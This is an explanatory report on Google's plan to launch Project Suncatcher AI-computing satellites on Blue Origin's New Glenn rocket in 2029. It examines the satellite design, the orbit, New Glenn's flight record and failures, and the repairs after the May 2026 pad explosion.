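# New Glenn as the Rocket for Google's Project Suncatcher Launch in 2029

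## What Google booked and what the mission has to do

On November 19, 2026, Google and the rocket company Blue Origin announced an agreement to launch several Google satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket in the first quarter of 2029. The satellites will carry computers for running AI programs as part of Project Suncatcher, a Google research project on whether AI computing can work in orbit on solar power. New Glenn is a heavy-lift rocket, a class that can carry roughly 20 to 50 tonnes to low Earth orbit (LEO), the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. It had flown three times before the announcement but had been out of service since a fourth vehicle exploded on the launch pad in May.

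### The terms of the agreement

Reuters reported the main terms in *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026), published by The Express Tribune. The flight will be Google's first heavy-lift launch dedicated to Suncatcher, so Google will not share the rocket with other customers. Each satellite will carry tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips Google designs for its own AI programs, and have about as much computing capacity as one rack of servers in an ordinary data center. A rack is a cabinet about as tall as a person, and a large data center holds thousands of them. Travis Beals, who leads the project at Google, called Suncatcher a "long-term moonshot" in the company's blog post announcing the launch, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (2026).

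According to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026), Blue Origin did not disclose the number of satellites or the value of the deal. The companies also have not published the satellites' mass, their orbital altitude, the version of New Glenn that will carry them, or any penalty Blue Origin would pay for a delay.

The missing mass figure is the most awkward gap. It cannot be worked out from "one rack", because racks differ several-fold in how many chips they hold and how much power they draw, and a rack on the ground does not need its own solar panels or radiators. Altitude matters because a rocket can carry less to a higher orbit. The version matters because New Glenn comes in two sizes, and only the smaller has flown. Penalties matter because a customer with a strong contract may be able to keep its place in the launch queue when a launch company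 falls behind, but nobody outside the two companies knows how strong this contract is.

The date is a target. Blue Origin has a little over 25 months from the announcement until the quarter begins and 28 until it ends. A delay would set back an experiment, but nothing public suggests it would leave paying customers without a service. Three weeks before the deal, Rojas (2026) wrote in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that Google had not said when, or whether, Suncatcher would go beyond prototypes to a working system. Reuters cited experts who think commercial data centers in orbit may be years away because launches are expensive, the engineering is hard and satellite production is limited.

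### Project Suncatcher

Google published the design behind the project in November 2025 as *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). According to the paper, a solar panel in the right orbit can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as a panel at middle latitudes on the ground. People have proposed tapping that energy for decades, and the main obstacle has been getting it down to Earth. Google proposes putting the chips in orbit next to the panels, so that only prompts and answers have to travel between the satellite and the ground. Ordinary radio can carry those for a pilot project.

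Other engineers have proposed building orbital data centers as single structures, far too big for any rocket to carry, that people or robots would have to assemble in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues prefer many smaller satellites that fit on a rocket whole. Computing capacity in orbit would then grow only as fast as rockets could deliver the satellites.

But splitting the computer into pieces requires very fast links between them. Large AI training jobs run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and in Google's data centers each chip has a connection of hundreds of gigabits per second. The laser links that satellites use today carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, while Google's design needs about 10,000. The transceivers in ordinary fiber-optic networks can reach that rate, but they need to receive hundreds of microwatts of light, and a conventional long-range satellite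 link delivers about one microwatt.

Google's remedy is to fly the satellites close together. A laser beam widens as it travels, so over long distances the received power falls with the square of the distance, and a link one-tenth as long receives a hundred times the light. In the team's example of a 5,000 km link, the beam spreads to a radius of at least 95 m, and a telescope 10 cm across catches at most 1.6 microwatts of the 5 watts transmitted. Within a few hundred kilometers, the fiber-optic equipment receives enough light to work. Within about a kilometer, several beams fit side by side, which raises the capacity further. In a laboratory test over a short path, the team used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 gigabits per second in each direction, which is still well below the goal.

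The paper's worked example is a cluster of 81 satellites in one orbital plane, at an average altitude of 650 km. They fly inside a circle of 1 km radius, with neighbors about 100 to 200 m apart. The example is only an illustration, and the "several" satellites of 2029 would be far fewer, but it helps explain why a dedicated launch suits the project, since satellites that have to fly together are easiest to deliver together.

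Сизов (2026), in *Перший супутник для центру обробки даних Google працює онлайн і пише вірші*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes Suncatcher as largely alone among orbital data center projects in planning connections fast enough for satellites to share one computing job. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes a single long, panel-shaped satellite that uses half-meter copper connections in place of Google's laser links.

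Mass is the design factor that matters most for the launch, and cooling adds a good deal of it. Space has no air to carry heat away, so pipes must move it from the chips to radiators, which emit it as infrared light. According to Rojas, Beals told reporters that the radiators are among the heaviest components of the satellite now in orbit. Shielding also adds mass. Google's radiation estimate assumes shielding equivalent to about 10 mm of aluminum, behind which a TPU would absorb about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) over a five-year mission.

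The chips seem to tolerate radiation well enough. When Google's team tested them in a proton beam, the memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, but the team found no permanent failure from accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad. Single particles can still corrupt a calculation without warning. The team estimates about one such error in three million answers, which it considers probably acceptable for running a model, but the effect on training needs more study. The paper's economic case depends on launch prices falling to about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s.

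### The steps before 2029

Google has one Suncatcher satellite in orbit so far, a prototype it built with Planet, a company that operates Earth-imaging satellites. Google announced the launch on October 1, 2026, in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026). A SpaceX Falcon 9 carried the satellite from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on Transporter-18, a rideshare mission with more than a hundred other spacecraft on board. Rideshare customers accept the operator's date and orbit, whereas a dedicated launch gives the customer far more say over both.

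The prototype holds four TPUs and generates at most one kilowatt of power, about as much as a microwave oven uses. After roughly three weeks of checks, Google's engineers sent a prompt to Gemma 4, an AI model stored on the satellite, which returned a haiku about being in space. Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, called this the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit.

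Stanciuc (2026), in *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*, reports that the satellite has power for only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes. Rojas puts the limit at 15 minutes and attributes it to heat. Power and heat may both limit the run time. The satellite is far from running continuously, and Beals himself called it "a very minimal test".

So the haiku is good evidence that a TPU can survive a launch, with its vibration and acceleration of up to ten times gravity, and then run a model in orbit for some minutes. It provides little evidence of how the chip would handle months of radiation or large amounts of heat. Google is now testing for both and hopes to keep the satellite working for a year.

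If the chips hold up, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, which will generate more power and test laser links with each other. EconoTimes' *Google’s Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026) calls that mission "potential", which seems fair since the results aren't in yet. The plan has also changed since Google and Planet first intended to fly two prototypes by early 2027, and Blue Origin did not explain in its announcement how that earlier plan relates to the 2029 flight.

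The 2029 mission is a big jump from the prototype. A rack of AI servers typically draws tens of kilowatts, and some draw more than a hundred. A satellite with a rack's capacity would have to supply that power and shed the resulting heat nearly all the time, while the prototype handles one kilowatt and works in bursts. The 2027 pair is the only step Google has announced before the 2029 launch. If the pair flies late in 2027, engineers will have about twelve months to apply what they learn to satellites that must be finished, tested and at the launch site by the end of 2028, so Google could miss the date even if the rocket is ready.

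### Why a dawn-dusk orbit

A typical satellite in LEO circles Earth in about an hour and a half and can spend more than a third of that time in Earth's shadow. Its computers would have to stop on every orbit or run on heavy batteries. Google's design avoids most of this with a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. Seen from the Sun, the orbit looks almost like a full circle around Earth, so the planet rarely blocks the sunlight. Rojas reports that this orbit spares the prototype heavy batteries. The prototype still has some storage, since a Google employee whom Stanciuc cites wrote that Gemma had run on stored solar energy.

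The orbit also has to stay lined up with the Sun through the year. If Earth were perfectly round, the plane of the orbit would keep its direction relative to the stars as Earth travels around the Sun. An orbit that faced the Sun in March would then be edge-on to it by June and would pass through Earth's shadow on every lap. To keep facing the Sun, the plane must turn a full circle each year, or just under one degree a day. An orbit that does this is called a sun-synchronous orbit (SSO), and the dawn-dusk orbit is the version that follows the day-night line.

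Earth's shape does the turning, at no cost in fuel. The planet is about 43 km wider across the equator than from pole to pole, and the extra mass around its middle pulls a satellite on a tilted orbit toward the equator. Because the satellite is moving, the pull swivels the plane of the orbit around Earth's axis and leaves its tilt alone, much as a leaning top swivels without falling over. For a circular orbit the rate is

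dΩ/dt = −(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

Here Ω is the direction in which the plane points, J₂ is a measure of Earth's bulge (about 0.00108), R is Earth's radius at the equator, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed, and i is the inclination, the angle between the orbit and the equator. At the 650 km of Google's example, the factor multiplying cos i is about −7.1 degrees a day. The plane must turn by +0.986 degrees a day, so cos i must be about −0.139, which gives an inclination of 98 degrees. A satellite at this inclination passes close to the poles, rather than directly over them as it would at 90 degrees, and moves slightly against Earth's rotation.

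Each altitude therefore requires a particular inclination, and the rocket has to get both right. At 650 km, an inclination error of a tenth of a degree would cause the orbital plane to drift out of alignment with the Sun by about 4.5 degrees a year unless the satellites used their own propellant to correct it.

Even a perfect delivery gives only nearly continuous sunlight. For about three months around one of the solstices, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit at this altitude passes through Earth's shadow for up to about 20 minutes on each lap. The orbit also lengthens the delay in reaching some places on the ground, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept for the sake of power.

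A sun-synchronous orbit is harder to reach than the orbit used for a rocket's headline payload figure, because the rocket must get there without the push from Earth's rotation that it would get flying east. It must also lift off near dawn or dusk, when the launch site passes beneath the satellites' planned orbital plane.

### The rocket

New Glenn has two stages. Seven BE-4 engines, which burn liquefied natural gas, power the first stage, or booster, according to Blue Origin. The booster is reusable and lands on a ship. A photograph with Pashankar and Ludlow (2026), *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*, shows one arriving at Port Canaveral, Florida, aboard the landing vessel *Jacklyn* in November 2025. The upper stage takes the payload to its final orbit and flies only once. It has two BE-3U engines, each with 160,000 pounds of thrust in vacuum (about 710 kilonewtons),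 according to Blue Origin. During the climb, the payload sits inside a fairing, a protective shell seven meters across. Blue Origin launches New Glenn from Launch Complex 36 at Cape Canaveral.

New Glenn's two versions are named for their engine counts. The 7x2 has flown, and Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin* puts its capacity at 45 tonnes to LEO. The larger 9x4, which has not yet flown, has nine engines on the booster and four on the upper stage.

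### Five questions

Whether this launch can happen as booked depends on five questions. Their order matters because a "no" to any one makes the rest irrelevant.

1. Does the rocket work? Three flights are all the evidence there is, and Google needs the upper stage to place satellites accurately as well as the booster to get off the ground.
2. Is it repaired? Blue Origin has to deal with the cause of the May explosion and the damage from it before New Glenn can carry anything.
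3. Can it lift the load? The 45 tonnes apply to the easiest part of LEO, and Google's satellites, whatever they weigh, are going to a harder orbit.
4. Can it fly often enough? Google's flight is more than two years off, and how many missions Blue Origin can complete before then depends on its launch cadence, the number of launches it manages in a year.
5. Will Google's turn come on time? Other customers are on New Glenn's manifest, the list of missions that Blue Origin has agreed to fly. Two weeks after the Google announcement, as Wall (2026), in *Rocket megadeal*, reported, Amazon ordered 120 launches for its internet satellites.

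## Checking the flight record of New Glenn's three launches

New Glenn has reached orbit on all three of its flights, but on the third it left a customer's satellite too low to use. Blue Origin numbers the flights NG-1, NG-2 and NG-3. In the table, an orbit of 2,400 × 19,300 km has its lowest point 2,400 km above Earth and its highest point 19,300 km above Earth. The angle is the orbit's inclination.

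| | NG-1 | NG-2 | NG-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 16, 2025 | November 13, 2025 | April 19, 2026 |
| Payload | Blue Ring Pathfinder, test equipment | ESCAPADE, two NASA Mars probes | BlueBird 7, a communications satellite |
| Payload mass | Unconfirmed | 1.07 tonnes | 6.1 tonnes |
| Target orbit | 2,400 × 19,300 km, 30° | A waiting orbit far beyond the Moon, before Mars | 460 × 460 km, 49.4° |
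| Orbit reached | On target, to within 1% | On target | 265 × 485 km, 43.0° |
| Booster | Lost on the way down | Landed | Landed again (same booster) |
| Official finding | Booster engines failed to restart | No mishap | Leak froze a hydraulic line on the upper stage |

### NG-1 and NG-2

Blue Ring Pathfinder tested communications and other systems for Blue Ring, a space tug that Blue Origin is developing. It stayed attached to the upper stage throughout, according to Blue Origin's *New Glenn Mission NG-1* (2025), so the flight did not test releasing a satellite. The flight did test the upper stage's ability to restart, and Spaceflight Now's *History made* describes a successful second burn that put the stage in its target orbit about an hour and 20 minutes after launch.

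Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, said the error was less than 1%, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Blue Origin Rocket Reaches Intended Orbit on First Launch*. That is very good for a first flight, but Google needs more accuracy. An error of 1% in a 98-degree inclination would be almost a full degree, enough to put the orbit about 45 degrees out of line with the Sun in a year. The actual error may have been much smaller.

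The payload's mass is uncertain. Scientific American's *Blue Origin’s New Glenn Rocket Finally Takes Flight* gives 45,000 pounds, or about 20 tonnes, but Blue Origin's mission page gives no figure. The number may result from confusion with the rocket's advertised capacity of 45 tonnes, so it is weak evidence that New Glenn has carried a heavy load.

The booster came down in the Atlantic without landing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) investigation concluded that it could not restart its engines for the burn that slows it before it re-enters the thick part of the atmosphere, Via Satellite (2025) reported. Blue Origin said that three of the booster's seven engines had not re-ignited "properly", according to a Reuters report by Roulette. During the flight, the company had said that these three engines relit as intended and burned for nearly 30 seconds.

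Blue Origin listed seven corrective actions, most of them about how propellant reaches the engines. A falling stage with nearly empty tanks has to keep liquid, rather than gas, flowing into its engines, and the engines have to be at the right temperature when they start.

The next booster landed, so the changes seem to have worked. NG-2 carried ESCAPADE, a pair of small probes that will study the magnetic environment of Mars. The upper stage sent them toward a point about 1.5 million km from Earth, where they could wait for a good time to leave for Mars. The flight showed that New Glenn could release spacecraft and send them out of Earth orbit, but the pair weighed just over a tonne, a tiny load for a rocket this size.

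### What went wrong on NG-3

AST SpaceMobile builds BlueBird satellites to connect ordinary mobile phones from orbit. BlueBird 7 was New Glenn's first payload for a commercial customer. The flight was also New Glenn's first with a reused booster, although Blue Origin had replaced all seven engines, partly to test upgrades.

According to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin launches third New Glenn rocket* (2026), the booster separated after three minutes and nine seconds and landed about six minutes later. The upper stage finished its first burn roughly 12 minutes after liftoff and then coasted in a temporary orbit, with a second burn due at an hour and 10 minutes. During that burn, one of the stage's two BE-3U engines did not reach full thrust.

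The stage released BlueBird 7 anyway. Jonathan's Space Report (2026), a newsletter by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, gives the resulting orbit as 265 × 485 km at 43.0 degrees. The low point was 195 km below the target, and the inclination was 6.4 degrees too low.

The inclination error would take a much larger change in velocity to correct than the low point of the orbit. Raising the low point to 460 km would take only about 55 m/s. Turning an orbit through an angle θ takes 2v·sin(θ/2), where v is the satellite's speed, so a turn of 6.4 degrees at 7.6 km/s would take about 850 m/s.

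However, the satellite was lost because its altitude was too low. AST said BlueBird 7's propulsion could not raise it to the planned altitude, CBS News reported. The satellite's electric thrusters use little propellant but push only weakly. At 265 km there is still enough air to slow a satellite, probably faster than those thrusters could speed it up.

BlueBird 7 appears to have used its thrusters to bring itself down on April 20, the day after launch. De Selding reports in *AST SpaceMobile BlueBird 7 satellite, insured for $30M, is a total loss* that the satellite was a total loss, insured for $30 million. McDowell thinks the 28-tonne upper stage probably fired its engines to leave orbit, but in the wrong place, and has asked Blue Origin and the US authorities where it came down.

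Blue Origin led the investigation under FAA oversight and finished in 33 days. SpaceNews' *Blue Origin completes investigation into New Glenn launch failure* quotes the FAA, which identified the direct cause as "a cryogenic leak that froze a hydraulic line". The BE-3U engine burns liquid hydrogen, stored at about −253 °C, with liquid oxygen. Both are cryogenic propellants, meaning gases kept liquid by extreme cold. Hydraulic lines carry fluid under pressure to move parts such as valves, which may not move properly if the fluid freezes. With the line frozen, the engine produced less thrust than planned, and the stage never reached its target orbit.

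That explanation isn't enough to judge the next flight, because the FAA did not say which propellant leaked, what the hydraulic line controlled, or why the leak began. A bad seal on one stage would be a fairly small problem, but a line that runs too close to cold plumbing would be a problem on every stage Blue Origin has built. NG-1 had coasted for a similar time and restarted normally, which slightly favors a fault in one particular stage, but one good flight isn't enough to confirm that.

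Blue Origin had an earlier problem with ice in the hydraulics, when it called off the first attempt to launch NG-1 because ice had formed in a line on a power unit for some of the rocket's hydraulic systems. No public information connects the two problems.

The fixes are just as unclear. The FAA said Blue Origin had identified nine corrective actions, which it did not disclose, and that the FAA would verify them before the next launch. Engadget's *Blue Origin cleared to launch New Glenn rocket again after FAA investigation* says the company had already taken all nine. According to the Miami Herald, Blue Origin said only that it had put corrective measures in place. The FAA's job is to protect the public, so its clearance does not guarantee that the next payload will reach the right orbit.

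None of these changes has flown. The FAA cleared New Glenn on May 22, but the fourth vehicle exploded during a ground test on May 28, as Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) reported.

### What the same fault would mean for Google

For a customer, NG-1 was a better flight than NG-3. NG-1 put its payload in the right orbit despite losing its booster, while NG-3 recovered its booster but lost the satellite. Losing a booster costs Blue Origin money and may delay later missions, but the customer's satellites are already on their way to orbit by the time the booster comes down.

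Google's satellites would depend on the upper stage after roughly the first three minutes of flight. The harm from a weak burn would depend on what Blue Origin planned for that burn, but NG-3 gives an idea of how serious it could be. If the satellites reached 650 km with an inclination 6.4 degrees too low, their orbital plane would turn by only about 0.2 degrees a day and fall behind the Sun by nearly 0.8 degrees a day. In less than four months, a dawn-dusk orbit would become a noon-midnight orbit, with over a third of each lap in darkness.

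The satellites could correct the error only if they carried enough propellant to change their speed by about 840 m/s, which is a lot for satellites whose thrusters mainly hold formation. A low orbit would also be a problem because their large solar panels and radiators would experience more drag.

A dedicated launch also puts every satellite on the same rocket. AST lost one BlueBird and soon had three more in Florida, ready to fly on a SpaceX Falcon 9. A similar failure in 2029 could end Google's mission.

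Upper-stage faults are also harder to investigate. Engineers can take a recovered booster apart and look for worn or damaged parts. The upper stage doesn't come back, so they have to work from the measurements it transmitted and from tests on the ground. Blue Origin also builds a new upper stage for each flight, so each flight carries a new risk of a manufacturing fault.

### How little three flights prove

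Two successes in three attempts suggest a success rate of 67%, but that treats the record as if it were the rocket's true reliability. A slightly more careful estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for judging the next trial from a short record. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For New Glenn, the rule gives (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 3/5. It starts from the assumption that every success rate from zero to 100% was equally likely before the first flight. Each result then makes some rates more plausible and others less. After two successes and a failure, the weight of each rate p is proportional to p²(1 − p), and the weighted average is 60%.

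On the same assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the true success rate is between 25% and 90%. Even a rocket that succeeds 95% of the time would have at least one failure in its first three flights about one time in seven.

The estimate also depends on which events are counted. Counting the May explosion as a failure lowers it to 1/2, though the rocket was on the ground and had no satellites aboard. Booster landings also give 3/5, since two of three succeeded, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a payload will reach its orbit.

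More fundamentally, the rule assumes that every flight tests the same rocket, but New Glenn keeps changing. Blue Origin altered the booster after NG-1, tried engine upgrades on NG-3 and has now changed the upper stage. If the repair works, the NG-3 failure is weaker evidence about the next flight than the rule assumes. But a new part can bring a new fault, so the earlier successes are weaker evidence too.

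The BE-4 engine's clean flight record can be badly misleading, since Blue Origin traced the May explosion to an oxygen valve on a BE-4. New Glenn has flown with 21 different BE-4s, because Blue Origin lost the first booster and put new engines on the second before reusing it. All 21 got the rocket through its climb, so Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next engine works at 22/23, or 96%.

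Sixty percent is probably too low for a flight in 2029, because New Glenn will fly other missions before Google's. Google will learn far more from those flights than from the three so far. If ten more flights succeed before then, the same rule gives 13/15, or 87%. If the rocket fails again in the same way, Google will have good reason to consider moving its satellites to another rocket.

### Falcon Heavy and Vulcan

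SpaceX's Falcon Heavy had a strong early record, with all of its first three flights succeeding in 2018 and 2019. It made its twelfth flight in April 2026, according to Jonathan's Space Report, and has not lost a payload. Laplace's rule puts the chance that its next flight succeeds at 4/5 after three flights and 13/14 after twelve.

But SpaceX built Falcon Heavy largely from parts of the Falcon 9, which had already flown dozens of times, and the two rockets use essentially the same upper stage. The Space Review's *The great launch constraint* counts 165 Falcon 9 launches in 2025. SpaceX therefore flies the upper stage, the part that matters most to a satellite owner, several times a week. Blue Origin has flown New Glenn's upper stage only three times.

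Vulcan, from United Launch Alliance (ULA), is a closer match because it is also a new design and its first stage uses the same BE-4 engines as New Glenn's. Its first two flights, in 2024, both reached their planned orbits, although a solid rocket booster lost its nozzle on the second. The US Space Force certified Vulcan for military missions in March 2025.

In February 2026 another solid booster problem grounded Vulcan. By November ULA was investigating a failure that it suspected involved the first stage's fuel supply, according to SatNews' *ULA Clears Blue Origin BE-4 Engines, Focuses Vulcan Failure Probe* (2026). ULA had ruled out the BE-4 engines, which is good news for Blue Origin. But ULA's customers faced these later problems even though Vulcan's record after two flights was better than New Glenn's after three.

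AST lost the satellite on NG-3, but its chief strategy officer, Scott Wisniewski, told investors in May that such upper-stage trouble was "not uncommon early in programs" and that AST's next New Glenn launch would carry four satellites. He said this before the explosion, and AST has an interest in keeping its investors calm. His general point is still fair, because many rockets have failed early and become reliable later.

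### What New Glenn still has to show

The closest thing to an outside examination of New Glenn is certification for US national security launches. The Space Force buys nearly all military launches through one program, National Security Space Launch. In April 2025 it awarded SpaceX, ULA and Blue Origin contracts worth $13.5 billion under that program (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). But under the certification path Blue Origin chose, New Glenn must complete four successful launches before it can fly these missions, according to The Space Review.

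NG-1 and NG-2 were the first two of those flights. NG-3 failed, so New Glenn needs at least two more successes unless the Space Force changes the terms. The Space Force may want to move quickly, because military demand for rockets is growing faster than it can bring in new competitors, according to *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* (Novelly, 2026).

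Google does not need New Glenn to have this certification, but it would be useful evidence because the Space Force's engineers can examine designs, test results and repairs that Blue Origin keeps from the public. If they accept the upper-stage fix, that will be stronger evidence than Blue Origin's own assurance. Vulcan's troubles show that certification is still only a minimum standard.

Google can learn some of what it needs to know only from particular kinds of flight. Most urgently, it needs to see an upper stage with the NG-3 repairs coast for about an hour, restart both engines and reach its target. One success would be encouraging, but several with different stages would be much better, since a leak may not show up every time.

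New Glenn also has to carry a heavy payload. Its heaviest so far with a confirmed mass is BlueBird 7, at 6.1 tonnes, and a larger load means longer burns and greater stress on the structure. Amazon's first batch of internet satellites should be a good test because its 48 satellites will have a total mass of about 27 tonnes, and the upper stage will have to release all of them safely.

In September 2026, NASA added the larger 9x4 version of New Glenn to a contract for launching its missions (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Adds Blue Origin New Glenn 9x4 to Launch Services Contract*). If Blue Origin launches Suncatcher on the 9x4, successes with the 7x2 will count for less because the two versions have different upper stages, and Google should want to see the 9x4 fly several times first.

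New Glenn has never flown to a sun-synchronous orbit, which Google's satellites need. None of the missions publicly listed ahead of Google's has one as its stated destination, though several have undisclosed orbits. If none of those goes to a sun-synchronous orbit, Google's satellites will be the first that New Glenn takes to one.

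## Checking the repair after the May 2026 explosion

The rocket for New Glenn's fourth flight exploded at Launch Complex 36 on May 28, 2026, during a hotfire, a test in which the engines fire while the rocket stays bolted to the pad. Spaceflight Now reported that the launch could have come as soon as June 4. New Glenn had no other working pad, so Blue Origin has had to repair the launch site as well as fix an engine valve before the rocket can fly for any customer.

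### The explosion and the damage

In a hotfire, engineers rehearse launch day by fueling the rocket, running the flight software and starting the engines. During one on May 28, the seven BE-4 engines were igniting and throttling up when a fire broke out at the base of the booster, and the whole rocket exploded moments later, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year’s end* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix's *What's next for Blue Origin?* (2026), citing a Space Force briefing, reported that the blast shook the ground for miles but injured nobody.

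The 48 Amazon satellites due to fly were in another building during the explosion, although Byrne (2026) wrote in *Engine valve to blame for Blue Origin rocket explosion* that the payload was destroyed. Google should want the same precaution in 2029, because its experimental satellites would be hard to replace.

The main losses and survivors appear in Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), a log of the company's statements, and in a note by its chief executive, Limp (2026), in *New Glenn Return to Flight*:

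- **Destroyed:** the rocket, a lightning tower, some hydraulic cylinders, and the transporter-erector, the machine that carried New Glenn to the pad and tilted it upright.
- **Damaged:** the vehicle access tower, the tall steel structure beside the rocket.
- **Survived:** the tanks for liquid oxygen, liquid hydrogen and natural gas, the water tower, the hangar where Blue Origin assembles the rocket, the booster that flew NG-2 and NG-3, and three upper stages.

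Blue Origin was luckiest that the tanks survived, since Limp said replacements take a very long time to get. The surviving stages also helped, because the company did not have to build a new rocket before flying. But those three upper stages were already at the launch site when the company had only just finished investigating NG-3, so any hardware fix for the frozen hydraulic line probably had to be made to finished stages.

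The tower seems to have needed more work than Limp first suggested. On June 1 he said Blue Origin could repair it in place. Helicopter photographs showed bent or missing beams at its base, and by late June the company was assembling a large crane to take the tower apart, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). Blue Origin had rebuilt it by late October, according to SatNews' *Blue Origin Reconstructs Launch Complex 36 Tower, Targets November Return to Flight* (2026).

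### The oxygen valve

Limp announced on August 5, ten weeks after the explosion, that the failure had started at the main oxygen valve on one of the seven BE-4 engines. Inspections of the recovered wreckage confirmed this.

The valve controls the flow of liquid oxygen in the engine. Each BE-4 produces 640,000 pounds of thrust, or about 2,850 kilonewtons. With exhaust leaving at roughly 3 km/s, that takes about 950 kg of propellant a second, including over 700 kg of oxygen.

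The BE-4 also uses a demanding combustion cycle, which Blue Origin's *New Glenn Completes Second Stage Hotfire* calls "oxygen-rich staged combustion." In this cycle, nearly all the oxygen first goes through a small chamber called a preburner, where it burns with a little of the fuel. The hot gas, still mostly oxygen, spins a turbine that drives the propellant pumps. It then flows into the main chamber and burns with the rest of the fuel.

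The main oxygen valve usually sits between the oxygen pump and the preburner. It stays shut until the engine starts and then has to open on a precise schedule. If it opens too slowly, the preburner gets too little oxygen for its fuel and runs hotter than designed, because surplus oxygen keeps the temperature down. If the valve leaks, the escaping oxygen can feed a fire outside the engine. The valve can also catch fire, since many metals burn in high-pressure oxygen and a loose particle or a rubbing part may be enough to ignite them.

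The failure "originated at" the valve, but engineers still need to know why the valve failed. It could have been badly made, or well made to a design with too little margin, or dirt could have reached it from somewhere else. A fire at the base of the rocket fits all three explanations, and Limp's August statement did not say which of them, if any, was correct.

The remedy suggests that Blue Origin is worried about more than a single defective valve. Limp said the company was making "small modifications" to the valve, could quickly fit the new version to existing engines, and would have the hardware ready by the end of August. If the problem were a manufacturing defect in one valve, inspecting the others might have been enough. Blue Origin is also changing the valves on Vulcan's BE-4s, according to Spaceflight Now.

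By August, Blue Origin had tested valve components and whole engines, but Limp said the tests were meant to help the company understand the failure and choose a fix. It was still making the modified parts then. The tests are therefore decent evidence that Blue Origin understood the problem, but much weaker evidence that the finished valve works.

The company was also still working through what Limp called the "remaining fault tree analysis". A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and every event that could have led to it branching out below. Investigators use data and wreckage to rule out branches one by one. The branches still open in August matter because even a perfect valve repair might leave a second cause in place. For example, if debris in the pad's oxygen lines had damaged the valve, a tougher valve would help, but Blue Origin would also have to clean the lines. Updates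 from the investigation were still coming out on November 10.

Vulcan's failure on November 15, in which Amazon lost 40 satellites, has since provided a little more evidence. The rocket's two BE-4 engines apparently received too little fuel, so the first stage left the upper stage too low and too slow to reach orbit, according to Xinhua's *Preliminary review points to inadequate fuel supply in Vulcan rocket launch anomaly* (2026).

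Fuel and oxygen reach the engine through separate plumbing, so a fuel shortage is not evidence of a fault in the oxygen valve. If ULA kept to its plan, both engines had the modified valve, and neither blew up, which is mildly good news for New Glenn. But two engines are a small sample, and Vulcan's BE-4s lack the features that New Glenn's need for landing and reuse. *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'* (Wall, 2026) reports that ULA was still looking for the root cause on November 18. If ULA traces the shortage to something New Glenn shares, Blue Origin will have another repair to make.

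### The rebuilt pad

Blue Origin decided not to replace the transporter-erector. It had already been developing a different way of preparing the larger 9x4 version at a second pad, 36B, and brought that method forward for the rebuilt pad, 36A. Under the old procedure, crews assembled the whole rocket on its side, satellites included, and then tilted it upright. The new one has four steps:

1. Crews join the booster and upper stage horizontally in the hangar, lift them onto a transporter and roll them to the pad.
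2. A crane turns the rocket upright and lowers it onto a refurbished launch table, where a ring holds it down. Crews connect the lines that run between the rocket and the tower.
3. The satellites arrive at the base of the pad inside their fairing. The crane lifts them to the top of the rocket, and crews attach them.
4. The crane moves away, and the rocket is ready to launch.

Limp said this would allow more frequent launches as well as a faster rebuild. Part of the argument is that both pads will work the same way, so Blue Origin can switch a rocket between them. The change probably has a second advantage, which he did not state. Crews previously had to attach satellites in the hangar, so a rocket that had done its hotfire without them had to return there before launch. Now it may be able to stay on the pad after the hotfire until launch. A late satellite also need not delay work on the rocket.

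The procedure could also cause delays in other ways. Crews now do more of the work on the pad, so no other mission can use it in the meantime. Every launch needs at least two large outdoor lifts, and cranes have to stop in high winds. If engineers find a fault they can fix only in the hangar, they have to take the satellites off, lift the rocket off its table and lower it onto its side, whereas the transporter-erector could bring everything down in one movement. Google's first-quarter launch date at least avoids Florida's summer thunderstorms.

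Blue Origin already uses a crane to lift landed boosters off its ship and lay them on their sides, so it has some practice for the new lift, which is the same operation in reverse. But the new lift involves two joined stages, which are longer and heavier than a booster alone, and the crane operators have to set them down precisely on the hold-down ring.

No New Glenn has launched from the rebuilt pad. Computer models and practice lifts can show whether the rocket fits the table and the tower, but a launch exposes the new equipment to the heat, noise and vibration of seven engines at full thrust. Damage from the first launch could delay the second even if the satellites reach orbit safely.

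### The return date

Limp promised on June 1 that New Glenn would fly again before the end of 2026, and he repeated the promise on June 30. By then Blue Origin had completed the first two of the five phases in its recovery plan, securing the site and clearing it, and was making repairs. The remaining two phases were connecting and checking the pad's systems and making final preparations for flight.

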